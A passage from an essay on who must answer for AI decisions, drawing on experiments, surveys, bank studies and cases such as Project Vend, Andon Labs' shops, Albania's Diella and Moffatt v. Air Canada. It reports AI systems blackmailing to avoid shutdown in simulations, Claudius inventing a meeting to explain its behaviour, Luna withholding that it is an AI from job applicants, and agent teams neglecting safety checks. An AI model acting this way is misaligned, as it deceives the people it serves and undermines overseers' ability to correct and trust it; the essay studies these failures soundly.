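The experiments behind this argument show how easily a company could change the justifications a model gives. The researchers gave three models 100 dilemmas about keeping or revealing secrets. They also trained versions of each model on examples of people breaking norms of fairness and honesty for their own benefit. For one model, LLaMA, human readers examined 20 explanations in each condition. Without instructions about values, the ordinary version appealed to rules or moral principles in 80 percent of them, while the norm-breaking version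 appealed to self-interest in 85 percent. When told to value honesty and fairness, even the norm-breaking version cited moral principles every time. The ordinary version appealed to self-interest in 85 percent of cases when given the opposite instruction.

Training had a weaker effect on another model, Qwen, and all the dilemmas came from two basic scenarios. Even so, anyone who reads a lender's letters should ask what instructions the agents had, because a director who changed one line of those instructions might make every letter sound fairer.

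That is a problem for judging the agents by their accounts alone. A parliament or court can check the account it receives against other records, as the inquiry into Crichel Down did. *Follow the Norm* is more persuasive about reasons that support a decision, which people can assess no matter who wrote them.

An AI system may also state a sound moral judgment without acting on it. *Follow the Norm* recounts simulations from 2025 in which AI systems with harmless business goals made threats, including blackmail, to avoid being shut down, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that this was unethical.

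### Naming a safety lead

In the version of the baker's case where AI did most of the work, two systems together caused the wrongful refusal, and possibly neither would have noticed the problem even if both had explained themselves faithfully. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied failures of this kind and tested whether assigning responsibility to one agent prevents them.

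One of their tasks was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to 1,000 dollars per patient. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least 1,445 dollars. The agents therefore had to fall short of at least one goal. The researchers compared the choices of a single agent with those of a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model.

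With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. Someone who had tested a model alone, or in a team on one task, could not have predicted how a team would behave on the other.

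Srinivasan and colleagues used another AI model to read the transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they less often discovered that it was missing sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work. Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 percentage points higher than teams. Accounting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced this gap by 84 percent, to 3.9 points. These behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

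Social psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in human bystanders since the 1960s. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work or report concerns to the manager.

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for making sure the whole program met the safety goal, and was allowed to change any file. Teams with a lead scored 26.4 points higher than ordinary teams in the sepsis task, and 31.8 points higher if the manager also wrote a safety specification. The effect of a lead alone varied across models, and the study tested only Claude models. A similar role also helped teams writing consulting proposals. When teams using Claude Opus 4.1 had an independent ethics lead, another model rated their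 proposals more ethical than a single agent's.

The role of safety lead gave one agent a reason to look at the whole program and the power to change it. These resemble two of the four things a real answerer needs, access to the record and authority over the policy. The agent lacked the other two, since it had nothing to lose and no patient or relative was entitled to question it. Its instructions made it "responsible" for preventing harm, but nobody asked it to explain a missed case afterwards. The experiment is therefore evidence that a named role can improve control, but it doesn't show whether the agent in that role could answer for the result.

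The hospital would also have to defend the choice between spending more money and missing more patients. A safety lead could enforce that choice or describe its consequences, but a patient's family could reasonably ask who had decided that the lead should make the choice. If Sparrow and Flenady are right, a person would also have to vouch for the lead's reply.

The lender could appoint an AI agent to look for wrongful refusals across the form, the software that reads incomes and the tests, with permission to correct all three. The agent might have noticed that the form no longer recorded how often applicants were paid. If it had missed this, the director could at least learn from its log what it had tested and when. The director would then have to explain to the baker why the lender had relied on those tests.

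## Surveys and interviews with people who ask for answers and people who must give them

If the director writes to the baker, the baker may want to hear from a person or may only want an accurate explanation. The director may give the agents' reason or one that sounds better. Researchers have surveyed the public about what they expect from AI systems and watched bank staff explain AI decisions to customers. Surveys can show what people are likely to ask for, but they can't settle who owes an explanation, because a majority can be wrong about what people owe each other.

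### Judges and programs that decide on bail

Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, gave each participant eight cases from a set of 100 real ones from Broward County, Florida. In one survey, a human judge followed advice from either an AI program or another human judge. In the other, which was hypothetical, the program or a human judge made the decision alone. Each case description included whether the defendant had committed a new crime within two years. After attention checks, the surveys had 200 and 194 participants, all living in the US.

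Participants rated statements about eight kinds of responsibility on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). For humans and AI alike, they agreed most that the advisor or decision-maker should justify the advice or decision. They agreed least that it should take the blame or compensate anyone.

| Statement | How much higher human advisors scored than AI | How much higher human decision-makers scored than AI |
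|---|---|---|
| Has the authority | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Has the skills needed | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Has this as its task | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Should make sure it happens | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17 | No significant difference |
| Caused the outcome | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Deserves blame | No significant difference | No significant difference |
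| Deserves praise | No significant difference | 0.46 |
| Should compensate those harmed | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Participants thought the program had much less authority and skill than a judge, but they expected almost as much justification from it. They blamed a decision-maker about 1.1 points less for denying bail than for granting it, but their demand for a justification hardly depended on the decision or on what the defendant did next. This fits the idea that someone can owe an answer before anyone knows whether they did wrong.

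The surveys are good evidence that people want reasons for AI decisions, but weak evidence that they think an AI system can owe anyone reasons. Participants who agreed that the program "should justify" its decision may have meant that the program owes the defendant reasons, or that the court should buy a program that gives them. Participants also rated each advisor or decision-maker separately, so nobody had to choose between an answer from the program, the judge and the court.

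The low scores for compensation may reflect the setting. Lima and colleagues point out that at least 21 American states pay nothing to people who were wrongly imprisoned. Participants might expect more compensation from a lender that had caused someone to lose a business.

### The general and the AI pilot

The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that AI could create a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves it, and he worried that they would then look for a scapegoat. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, investigated this with a version of Sparrow's autonomous aircraft scenario. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and the other half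 that it was an AI system called EMEX2. Kneer and Christen analysed answers from 307 people: 103 in the US, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

Readers thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions, but they divided the responsibility differently. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary.

| | US | Japan | Germany |
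|---|---|---|---|
| How much less morally responsible the AI pilot was than the human pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| How much more morally responsible the general was for sending the AI pilot | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The average rating for the pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions. Readers seem to have moved responsibility from the pilot to the general instead of concluding that it had disappeared. But they held a general who sent an AI pilot less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb. That is roughly what we would expect if they thought control over using a system matters, but less than control over the act itself.

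Readers in the US and Germany also rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale. Kneer and Christen find this worrying because almost no philosopher thinks such a system can be morally responsible, and a company could exploit the public's willingness to blame the AI.

They take their results as support for Danaher, but they asked readers only about wrongness and about causal and moral responsibility, not about whether anyone should be punished or should explain what happened. A reader who gave the general a high rating might have wanted the general to go to prison or to give the soldiers' families a truthful account. Philosophers who deny that responsibility gaps exist can also cite the ratings, since most readers evidently found someone to hold responsible.

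Responsibility can also move from people to the AI. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers in which presenting the AI as an employee lowered individual accountability for errors by 9 percentage points and raised the AI's by 8. It also led them to find 18 percent fewer errors. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that an AI can't be accountable because nobody can hire it, fire it or review its performance. The missed errors are the more serious result. If the lender's staff expect the agents to answer for their own work, as colleagues would, they may check that work less carefully, and more applicants will need an answer.

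### Bank staff who explain decisions they did not make

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six were doctors who considered an AI system's suggestions but made the final decision themselves. Five worked with systems that assigned shifts or made recommendations their colleagues expected them to follow. The other five worked in banks, where an automated system approved or refused loans and they had to tell customers the decision.

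Lee and colleagues call these bank workers "explainers-of-record". One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations who both applied for a loan. The system approved one and refused the other, and all the officer could say was, "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers had seen customers go bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the system didn't account for what these circumstances meant, and they had few ways to add that information. The workers mostly wanted to know what a customer could change to get a different result, which many customers would also want to know.

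In some of the other workplaces, people had to explain themselves only when they disagreed with the AI. A recruiting director said that colleagues usually followed its recommendation and that anyone who didn't had to defend their choice to the team. This puts the duty to answer on the wrong person. At the lender, an employee who suspected that the agents had misread the baker's income would have to justify reopening the file, while one who ignored the problem would have nothing to explain.

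A worker at a chain of shops or restaurants asked why the scheduling system always seemed to put the same colleague at the bar. Explaining one shift wouldn't answer the question. The worker needed someone who could look at the whole pattern, as did the students whom the secretary agent kept turning away.

Interviews like these are good for showing how a problem arises, but they can't show how common it is. Even if the five bank workers had been a random sample, which they weren't, and all five had reported the same problem, the true share of such workers with that problem could plausibly be as low as 55 percent. The people in each role also came mostly from one industry, so the effects of the bank workers' role are hard to separate from those of banking.

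In *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) studied one large German bank in more depth. They interviewed 64 people in 2019, including 39 loan consultants. Consultants used to decide on loans themselves, but since 2017 a system had decided on private loans of up to 100,000 dollars. The consultant typed in the customer's details, received a decision within minutes and could not change it.

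Experienced consultants felt they had become data-entry assistants. People who had moved from jobs such as the reception desk were much happier, because the system let them work as consultants at all. Customers of both groups dealt with someone who could neither change nor fully explain the decision. So a company can't assume that its customers are getting proper answers just because its staff are content.

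The study also shows that some of the authority had moved to the system's supplier. After the refugee crisis of 2015, the system detected that people who had recently moved to Germany were more likely to default. It began refusing everyone who had lived there for less than six months, a rule that needed approval from the supplier's management board. Only a few people at the supplier knew how the system made decisions, and they didn't tell the bank's managers or staff. Someone at the supplier had therefore judged the rule acceptable and could have defended it to a refused customer, but the customer met only the consultant.

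### Reasons the system never gave

*'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) followed loan consultants at a German bank from 2019 to 2025. This appears to be the same bank as in the other study, since both describe about 135,000 employees and a system introduced in 2017, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently. However, the longer study included about 31 days of observation and conversations with 15 customers.

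When the system refused a loan, it gave the consultant a page of bullet points that approximated its reasons. Consultants often found these baffling. One couldn't see why the system had cited an "unstable financial situation" for someone with an above-average income and no debts. Consultants kept the screen turned away from customers and, without admitting their confusion, offered reasons from their own experience, such as a bad credit history or a new income threshold caused by inflation. "How should the customer know?" one of them asked. When a customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that his credit history must contain something he didn't know about.

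Unlike most people in the choice-blindness experiments, these consultants knew they were replacing the real reasons with their own. They wanted customers to keep seeing them as experts, and some feared losing their jobs if customers realized how little they now did.

Putting a human between the AI and the customer can therefore make an explanation less faithful. The agents' own letter would at least have shown the baker the incorrect income figure, but a consultant who blamed the baker's credit history would hide that error. The baker might then spend months trying to repair a credit record with nothing wrong in it.

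Mayer and colleagues compared the bank with two other companies. At a seed company, an AI system had taken over separating good seeds from bad. At a consumer goods company, another system chose which job candidates to interview.

| | Loan consultants | Seed sorters | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they had to convince | Customers, usually in a single meeting | Supply chain managers, whom they dealt with regularly | Senior managers, whom they dealt with regularly |
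| What they did at first | Hid the AI's reasons and gave their own | Hid the AI's reasons and gave their own | Presented the AI's scores as objective facts |
| What they did later | Much the same | Learned to interpret the AI's images | Redesigned the AI's reports |

At first, the seed sorters blamed a bad batch on its colour or size, whatever the system's reason had been. The supply chain managers complained because they needed more detail to decide which country to send each batch to. The sorters then studied the system's images, researched how features in them related to the way the plants grew, and began meeting the managers every week. The recruiters changed too, after senior managers asked questions such as whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad.

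Mayer and colleagues attribute the difference partly to repeated contact. The managers could keep complaining until the explanations improved, but a bank customer usually deferred to the consultant and sometimes tried another bank. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), a later article about the same research, adds that several customers who asked follow-up questions had noticed the loan officers' confusion. The bank could lose customers without its consultants learning why.

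But the companies also differ in how much their workers can learn about outcomes, which may be just as important. Seed sorters can find out whether a feature in an image predicts slow growth because someone plants the seeds, while loan consultants never find out whether a refused customer would have repaid. More meetings with customers might make consultants' explanations clearer without making them more accurate.

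The study also measures success by whether people understood and accepted an explanation, which doesn't show that it was faithful. One supply chain manager used the sorters' explanations to reject buyers' complaints and refuse refunds. The sorters may well have been right, but the manager could have used a convincing false explanation in the same way.

### Explanations that people avoid or believe too easily

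Better explanations help only if staff read them. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, in which participants acted as loan officers and used an AI system's predictions to decide on real 10,000-dollar loans. Chan found that people avoid examining an AI system's reasons when doing so would make them morally uncomfortable. Harvard's summary of the study links this avoidance to conflicts between fairness and financial incentives.

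A credit director with a bonus for keeping defaults low could face such a conflict. If the agents' reasons might show that they were treating some district or ethnic group unfairly, the director would have a motive not to read them. Access to the record is one of the four things a real answerer needs, but it wouldn't help the applicants if the director left the record unread, as Pritchard did with her company's accounts.

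People who do read explanations may trust them too much. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a study in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. The study found that an AI system that explained its reasoning could lead people to worse decisions than one that only made a recommendation. When the baker complains, the director would probably do better to read the application and form a view before reading what the agents wrote.

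### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human protects the system and the reputation of whoever built it.

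SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) applies this idea to the common advice that companies should name a human for every AI decision. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG surveyed 29 experts, 72 percent of whom agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision-makers. The accompanying article recommended naming an accountable human for each decision and sharing responsibility among the developers, the company and the people who decided how to use the system. SmarterArticles points out that naming someone is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility, so the blame may fall on an employee who signed a form.

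The bank studies support part of this worry, since they show people having to explain decisions they didn't control. They are weaker evidence about blame, because the consultants described losing status and worrying that the bank would no longer need them, not being punished for the system's mistakes.

The surveys don't test Elish's idea directly either, because they covered judges, advisors, a pilot and a general, but no employee who merely passed on a machine's decision. Participants did assign some responsibility to the AI and to the person who sent it into action, so the nearest human may not always absorb all the blame.

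An employee without control can still make a decision look more legitimate than it is. The German bank's business depended on personal advice, and one consultant spoke of the need to show customers that seeing a consultant was better than applying online. A customer who met a consultant in person would naturally assume that someone had considered the application.

Someone more senior would have the authority to do the job but not necessarily the knowledge. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how an AI system can summarize an analyst's careful assessment, a manager can turn the summary into a briefing and an executive can approve it. If each step drops a few caveats, the executive may approve something the original assessment didn't support, even though nobody made an obvious mistake. Hill proposes this as a theory and doesn't measure how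 often it happens, but something similar happened at TSB, where the supplier's letter wasn't included in the board's papers.

If the director handled disputed refusals, the employee who took the baker's call would only have to read out the agents' reason as written, say so if they didn't understand it, and record anything the agents had missed. Lee and colleagues similarly recommend giving such workers explanations they can pass on and a way to correct cases the system got wrong. An employee who can say "I don't know, but the director can find out and change the decision" has less reason to invent an answer and gives the baker less reason to blame them.

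## Businesses and public offices run by AI: who answered

Few organizations let AI make most of their operating decisions. A small company, Andon Labs, helped set up the best documented of these. It puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to find out how the agents fail. The businesses sell snacks, candles and coffee, so their mistakes usually do less harm than a wrongly refused loan, but some customers have been unhappy and one employee lost a job. A government and an airline have also faced questions about who is responsible for their AI systems.

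### The shop in the lunchroom

In early 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* explains that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and how to reply to customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

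The shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. One employee asked why it gave a discount to Anthropic staff when they were nearly all of its customers. Claudius promptly replied that this was an excellent point and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

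Claudius also gave a false explanation of its own behaviour. On 31 March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it sent several emails to Anthropic's security team. It then claimed that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. Its notes recorded a meeting where the security team had told it this, but the meeting never happened.

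Here the agent's explanation matched its notes and both were false, so checking one against the other would not have exposed the problem. Anthropic could find this out because the meeting would have involved its own staff. The credit director would find it harder to check a note saying that the agents had compared an applicant's income with the limit.

Anthropic's answer was less complete than Claudius's but more honest. The company listed some ways the setup had misled the agent, such as telling it that its Slack messages were emails, and admitted that it did not know what had triggered the episode.

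Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models and better tools eliminated most of the losses, and the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius still had to check with a human before buying anything, so the shop was not fully AI-run. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash to approve financial decisions. Cash approved roughly eight out of nine of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and refused more than 100.

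Anthropic suspects that the chief executive did little good because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another time, Claudius began negotiating to pay an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge from thieves. A colleague pointed out that this was below California's minimum wage and that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius replied that the chief executive would have to approve the offer anyway. Someone who gets this reply from a junior employee can usually take the question to a person who knows more, but here the chief executive was the same model in another role.

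In both phases, humans explained what had gone wrong and had the power to act on it. They rewrote the agents' instructions, changed their tools and removed a staff member whom Claudius had declared the new chief executive. Anthropic chose which incidents to publish, but it did let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop in their newsroom. They too found ways to get things for free, so Anthropic's account isn't the only evidence that the agent was gullible.

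### Luna and the late employee

Andon Labs moved from a fridge to a full shop in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market in San Francisco. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the lab signed a three-year lease and gave $100,000 and a corporate card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It told Luna to make a profit. The lab's launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, describes Luna as free to do "whatever it wanted" with the space. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves.

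In August, news spread that Luna had dismissed one of these attendants for being late to 17 of 23 shifts. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presented the dismissal as a first glimpse of life under an AI boss. Luna acted less independently than that headline suggests. It had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs acknowledged in a post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), that it had to remind Luna to act. A staff member asked Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable.

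Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. The staff member told Luna that the employee had already received warnings, and after more prompting it agreed to dismiss the employee. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Suppose the employee had asked, as in Shoemaker's test, why they were dismissed instead of warned again. Luna could have cited the policy and the 17 late arrivals, but it had considered both and still recommended a warning. The staff member supplied the further reason for dismissal and kept pressing. The staff member may have been right, since Luna had overlooked warnings it had issued itself. But the staff member could explain the choice of dismissal better than Luna could, and the headlines attributed the decision to Luna.

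The lab got a good story by attributing the decision to the AI. An ordinary employer could conveniently do the same to hide a manager's part in an unpopular dismissal. The AI would then take the blame for humans, the reverse of the "moral crumple zone" Elish described, in which humans take the blame for an automated system's failures.

According to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Andon Labs says that people step in only if the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. Lukas Petersson, one of its founders, didn't think the dismissal was illegal or unethical, yet staff prompted it, supplied a missing fact and approved it. The lab may not count prompting as stepping in. Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes the lab's businesses as having zero human "decision-makers", but people may still have a good deal of influence on the decisions that matter most.

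Petersson also gave the public explanation, telling reporters that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. His comparison is plausible, since the employee was late to three-quarters of their shifts, but nobody tested it, and it makes the lab's product look kinder. The lab's admission that Luna needed reminding is fairly credible, because it weakens the claim that Luna runs the shop alone. Andon Labs has a stake in both stories. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" and says the company is building a safe autonomous organization.

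### Whom customers and applicants could ask

Andon Labs formally employs everyone at the shop and guarantees their pay, so employees can take grievances to a human employer. Outsiders have found it harder to work out whom to ask. Luna interviewed job applicants by phone, sometimes for only five minutes, and did not always say it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that saying so in the advertisement would confuse candidates and put off good ones. That explanation is clear and quite possibly true, but it means Luna withheld a fact because applicants might act on it. An applicant who didn't know that an AI had turned them down would have no reason to ask who had approved its methods.

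Customers, by contrast, knew about Luna but not about the people behind it. Andon Market's home page introduced Luna as the shop's owner, although the lab had signed the lease and put up the money. Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* asked Luna about union busting and whether an AI deserves pay. Luna replied, but could not commit the lab to a policy on unions.

Readers of the forum Hacker News doubted that Luna was really in charge, and one asked for logs that separated its decisions from those of humans. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, replied that Luna made dozens of decisions a day, such as ordering tinned seafood and changing an employee's schedule, mostly without human input. It added that Luna took problems to "the Board" and owned the outcomes. Luna's description of its independence is a poor substitute for a log, particularly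 since its employer's staff later had to remind it of its own attendance policy.

In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, from the digital psychiatry division of a Boston hospital, tried to buy mugs at the shop. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty couldn't take any payment because nobody had authorized it. The pair then emailed with Luna for about two weeks. Luna sent payment links that failed and contradictory instructions, and sometimes didn't reply. The mugs arrived broken. The employee was in a similar position to the bank staff who pass on decisions they can't change, but had no decision to pass on.

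Another employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". Ynet quotes workers who found the arrangement nauseating. These reactions are compatible, since workers can enjoy having a boss who is hardly there until they need something from the boss.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month and put an agent called Mona in charge. The lab told Euronews (2026) that Mona had obtained the permits, designed the menu, found suppliers and hired the baristas, who make and serve the coffee. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), Mona runs on Google's Gemini, and by early May the café had made about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

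In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes the lab's report on mistakes made by its AI, Mona. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones.

The baristas responded by putting Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them, which they called the "Hall of Shame". This was a fairly effective way to hold a manager to account, because it kept a record that Mona didn't write and showed it to people who might ask the lab about it. But Mona couldn't feel ashamed, so any improvement had to come from the people who could change its instructions.

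Fortune reports that Swedish labour inspectors also examined the café and that it passed. Unlike the customers reading about the eggs, inspectors can require an employer to answer them. The result is evidence that the working conditions were acceptable, but a rejected applicant can't learn from it why Mona hired somebody else.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania appeared to go much further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI minister called Diella. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reported that Diella would award all government contracts with private companies. Bribery and threats had long affected these decisions, and software can't be bribed. If Diella had been a minister in the full sense, members of parliament would have had to question a program about why it chose one company over another.

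The new cabinet of 16 that President Bajram Begaj approved on 15 September did not include Diella. DW reports that Article 2 of the decree instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. So Rama answers to parliament for Diella, much as British ministers answer for officials whose decisions they never saw.

Diella addressed parliament three days later and told members that it was there to help people, not replace them, according to Fortune (2025). Opposition members objected. Even if a program can assert something, the speech was no substitute for ministerial responsibility. Dugdale's statement on Crichel Down mattered because he had to face a debate afterwards and could commit the government to putting things right.

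Diella's role is also narrower than Rama first announced. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains that the system helps draft the government's requirements, sets eligibility criteria and price limits, and checks that bids are complete. A human procurement expert must review its recommendations at each stage before they become official, and the system should leave an audit trail. A losing bidder could therefore ask the expert about the contract, and parliament could ask Rama why the government relies on Diella.

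This division is sensible in principle, but whether it works depends on how many recommendations each expert has to review. The decree also settles only who must answer. It does not show that Rama has explained a disputed contract or could do so.

Rama has something to lose, because he promised that procurement would be completely free of corruption. That promise gives him a reason to supervise Diella closely, but also a reason not to look for evidence that it has failed. He has since announced 83 AI assistants, which he called Diella's children, for members of his own party in parliament. If those members use the assistants to prepare for debates, they will be getting help from the same software they are supposed to question the government about.

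### The airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from a customer whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after the trip, and the airline refused.

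Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat. After seeing it, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon but refused the refund. It argued before the tribunal that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called a remarkable submission. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

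Rivers gave careful reasons for finding Air Canada liable and making it pay, but Moffatt never learned whether the chatbot had relied on an old policy, misread the current one or made the rule up. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was, and didn't explain why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another.

Yet Air Canada seems to meet all four conditions for a real answerer. It presumably had access to the chatbot's records, could change both the chatbot and the fare policy, stood to lose money, and owed this particular customer a duty of care. So the conditions make a good answer possible but do not guarantee one. Air Canada also had very little to lose. Finding out why the chatbot was wrong could easily have cost more than 812 dollars in engineers' time, so a company that cared only about this claim would have done better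 to pay it.

Moffatt had no way to investigate how the airline had tested its chatbot, but the airline's failure to show that it had been careful counted against it. Kiener's reversed burden of proof would make this pressure to answer explicit. The pressure would also be more effective if more money were at stake or if many customers could bring their claims together.

### Those who volunteered and those who had to answer

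| Who could answer | Access to the record | Authority to change the policy | Something to lose | To whom they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for Project Vend | Yes, but it couldn't find the cause of the identity episode | Yes | A little money and some reputation | Anyone who read its reports |
| Andon Labs, for the shop and the café | Yes | Yes | Money, reputation and possible legal claims | Reporters and readers, and inspectors in Stockholm |
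| Luna, for the shop | Only what it remembered to look up | Over daily business | Nothing | Whoever phoned or wrote |
| Rama, for Diella | Through a planned audit trail | Yes | His office and his promise | Parliament |
| Air Canada, for its chatbot | Presumably | Yes | About 812 Canadian dollars | Moffatt and the tribunal |

Anthropic and Andon Labs gave the fullest explanations, although hardly anyone could have demanded them. They ran experiments to learn how AI agents fail, so an embarrassing failure was a useful result. Air Canada was a defendant, and an embarrassing detail could have helped the other side. Project Vend therefore does not show that companies which hand their decisions to AI will be open about what happens.

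Publishing a report also does not create a duty to anyone in particular. Andon Labs reported publicly on the eggs, but Torous and Noorily spent two weeks writing to Luna about their mugs.

The experiments were also small enough for people to watch closely. Andon Labs had about ten employees, and Luna started with three. Luna made dozens of decisions a day. If it made 50, or about 1,500 a month, one person watching full time would have more than six minutes for each, compared with the credit director's 14.4 seconds. The lab's ability to reconstruct a dismissal step by step is therefore weak evidence that a large lender could do the same for 1,000 disputed refusals.

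Companies that quietly let AI run their operations have no reason to write reports about it, so these few cases don't show how often such companies' customers and employees get a true answer. The law may matter more to those people than any developer's candour, and it differs between Andon Labs' two businesses. In Sweden, an employer who gives a permanent employee notice must state the grounds if the employee asks, while employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. If an agent in California dismissed someone because it had misread the rota, AB 316 would stop the company from blaming the AI's autonomy in court. But the company wouldn't have to disclose the mistake when it dismissed the employee, who would have little reason to sue without knowing about it.
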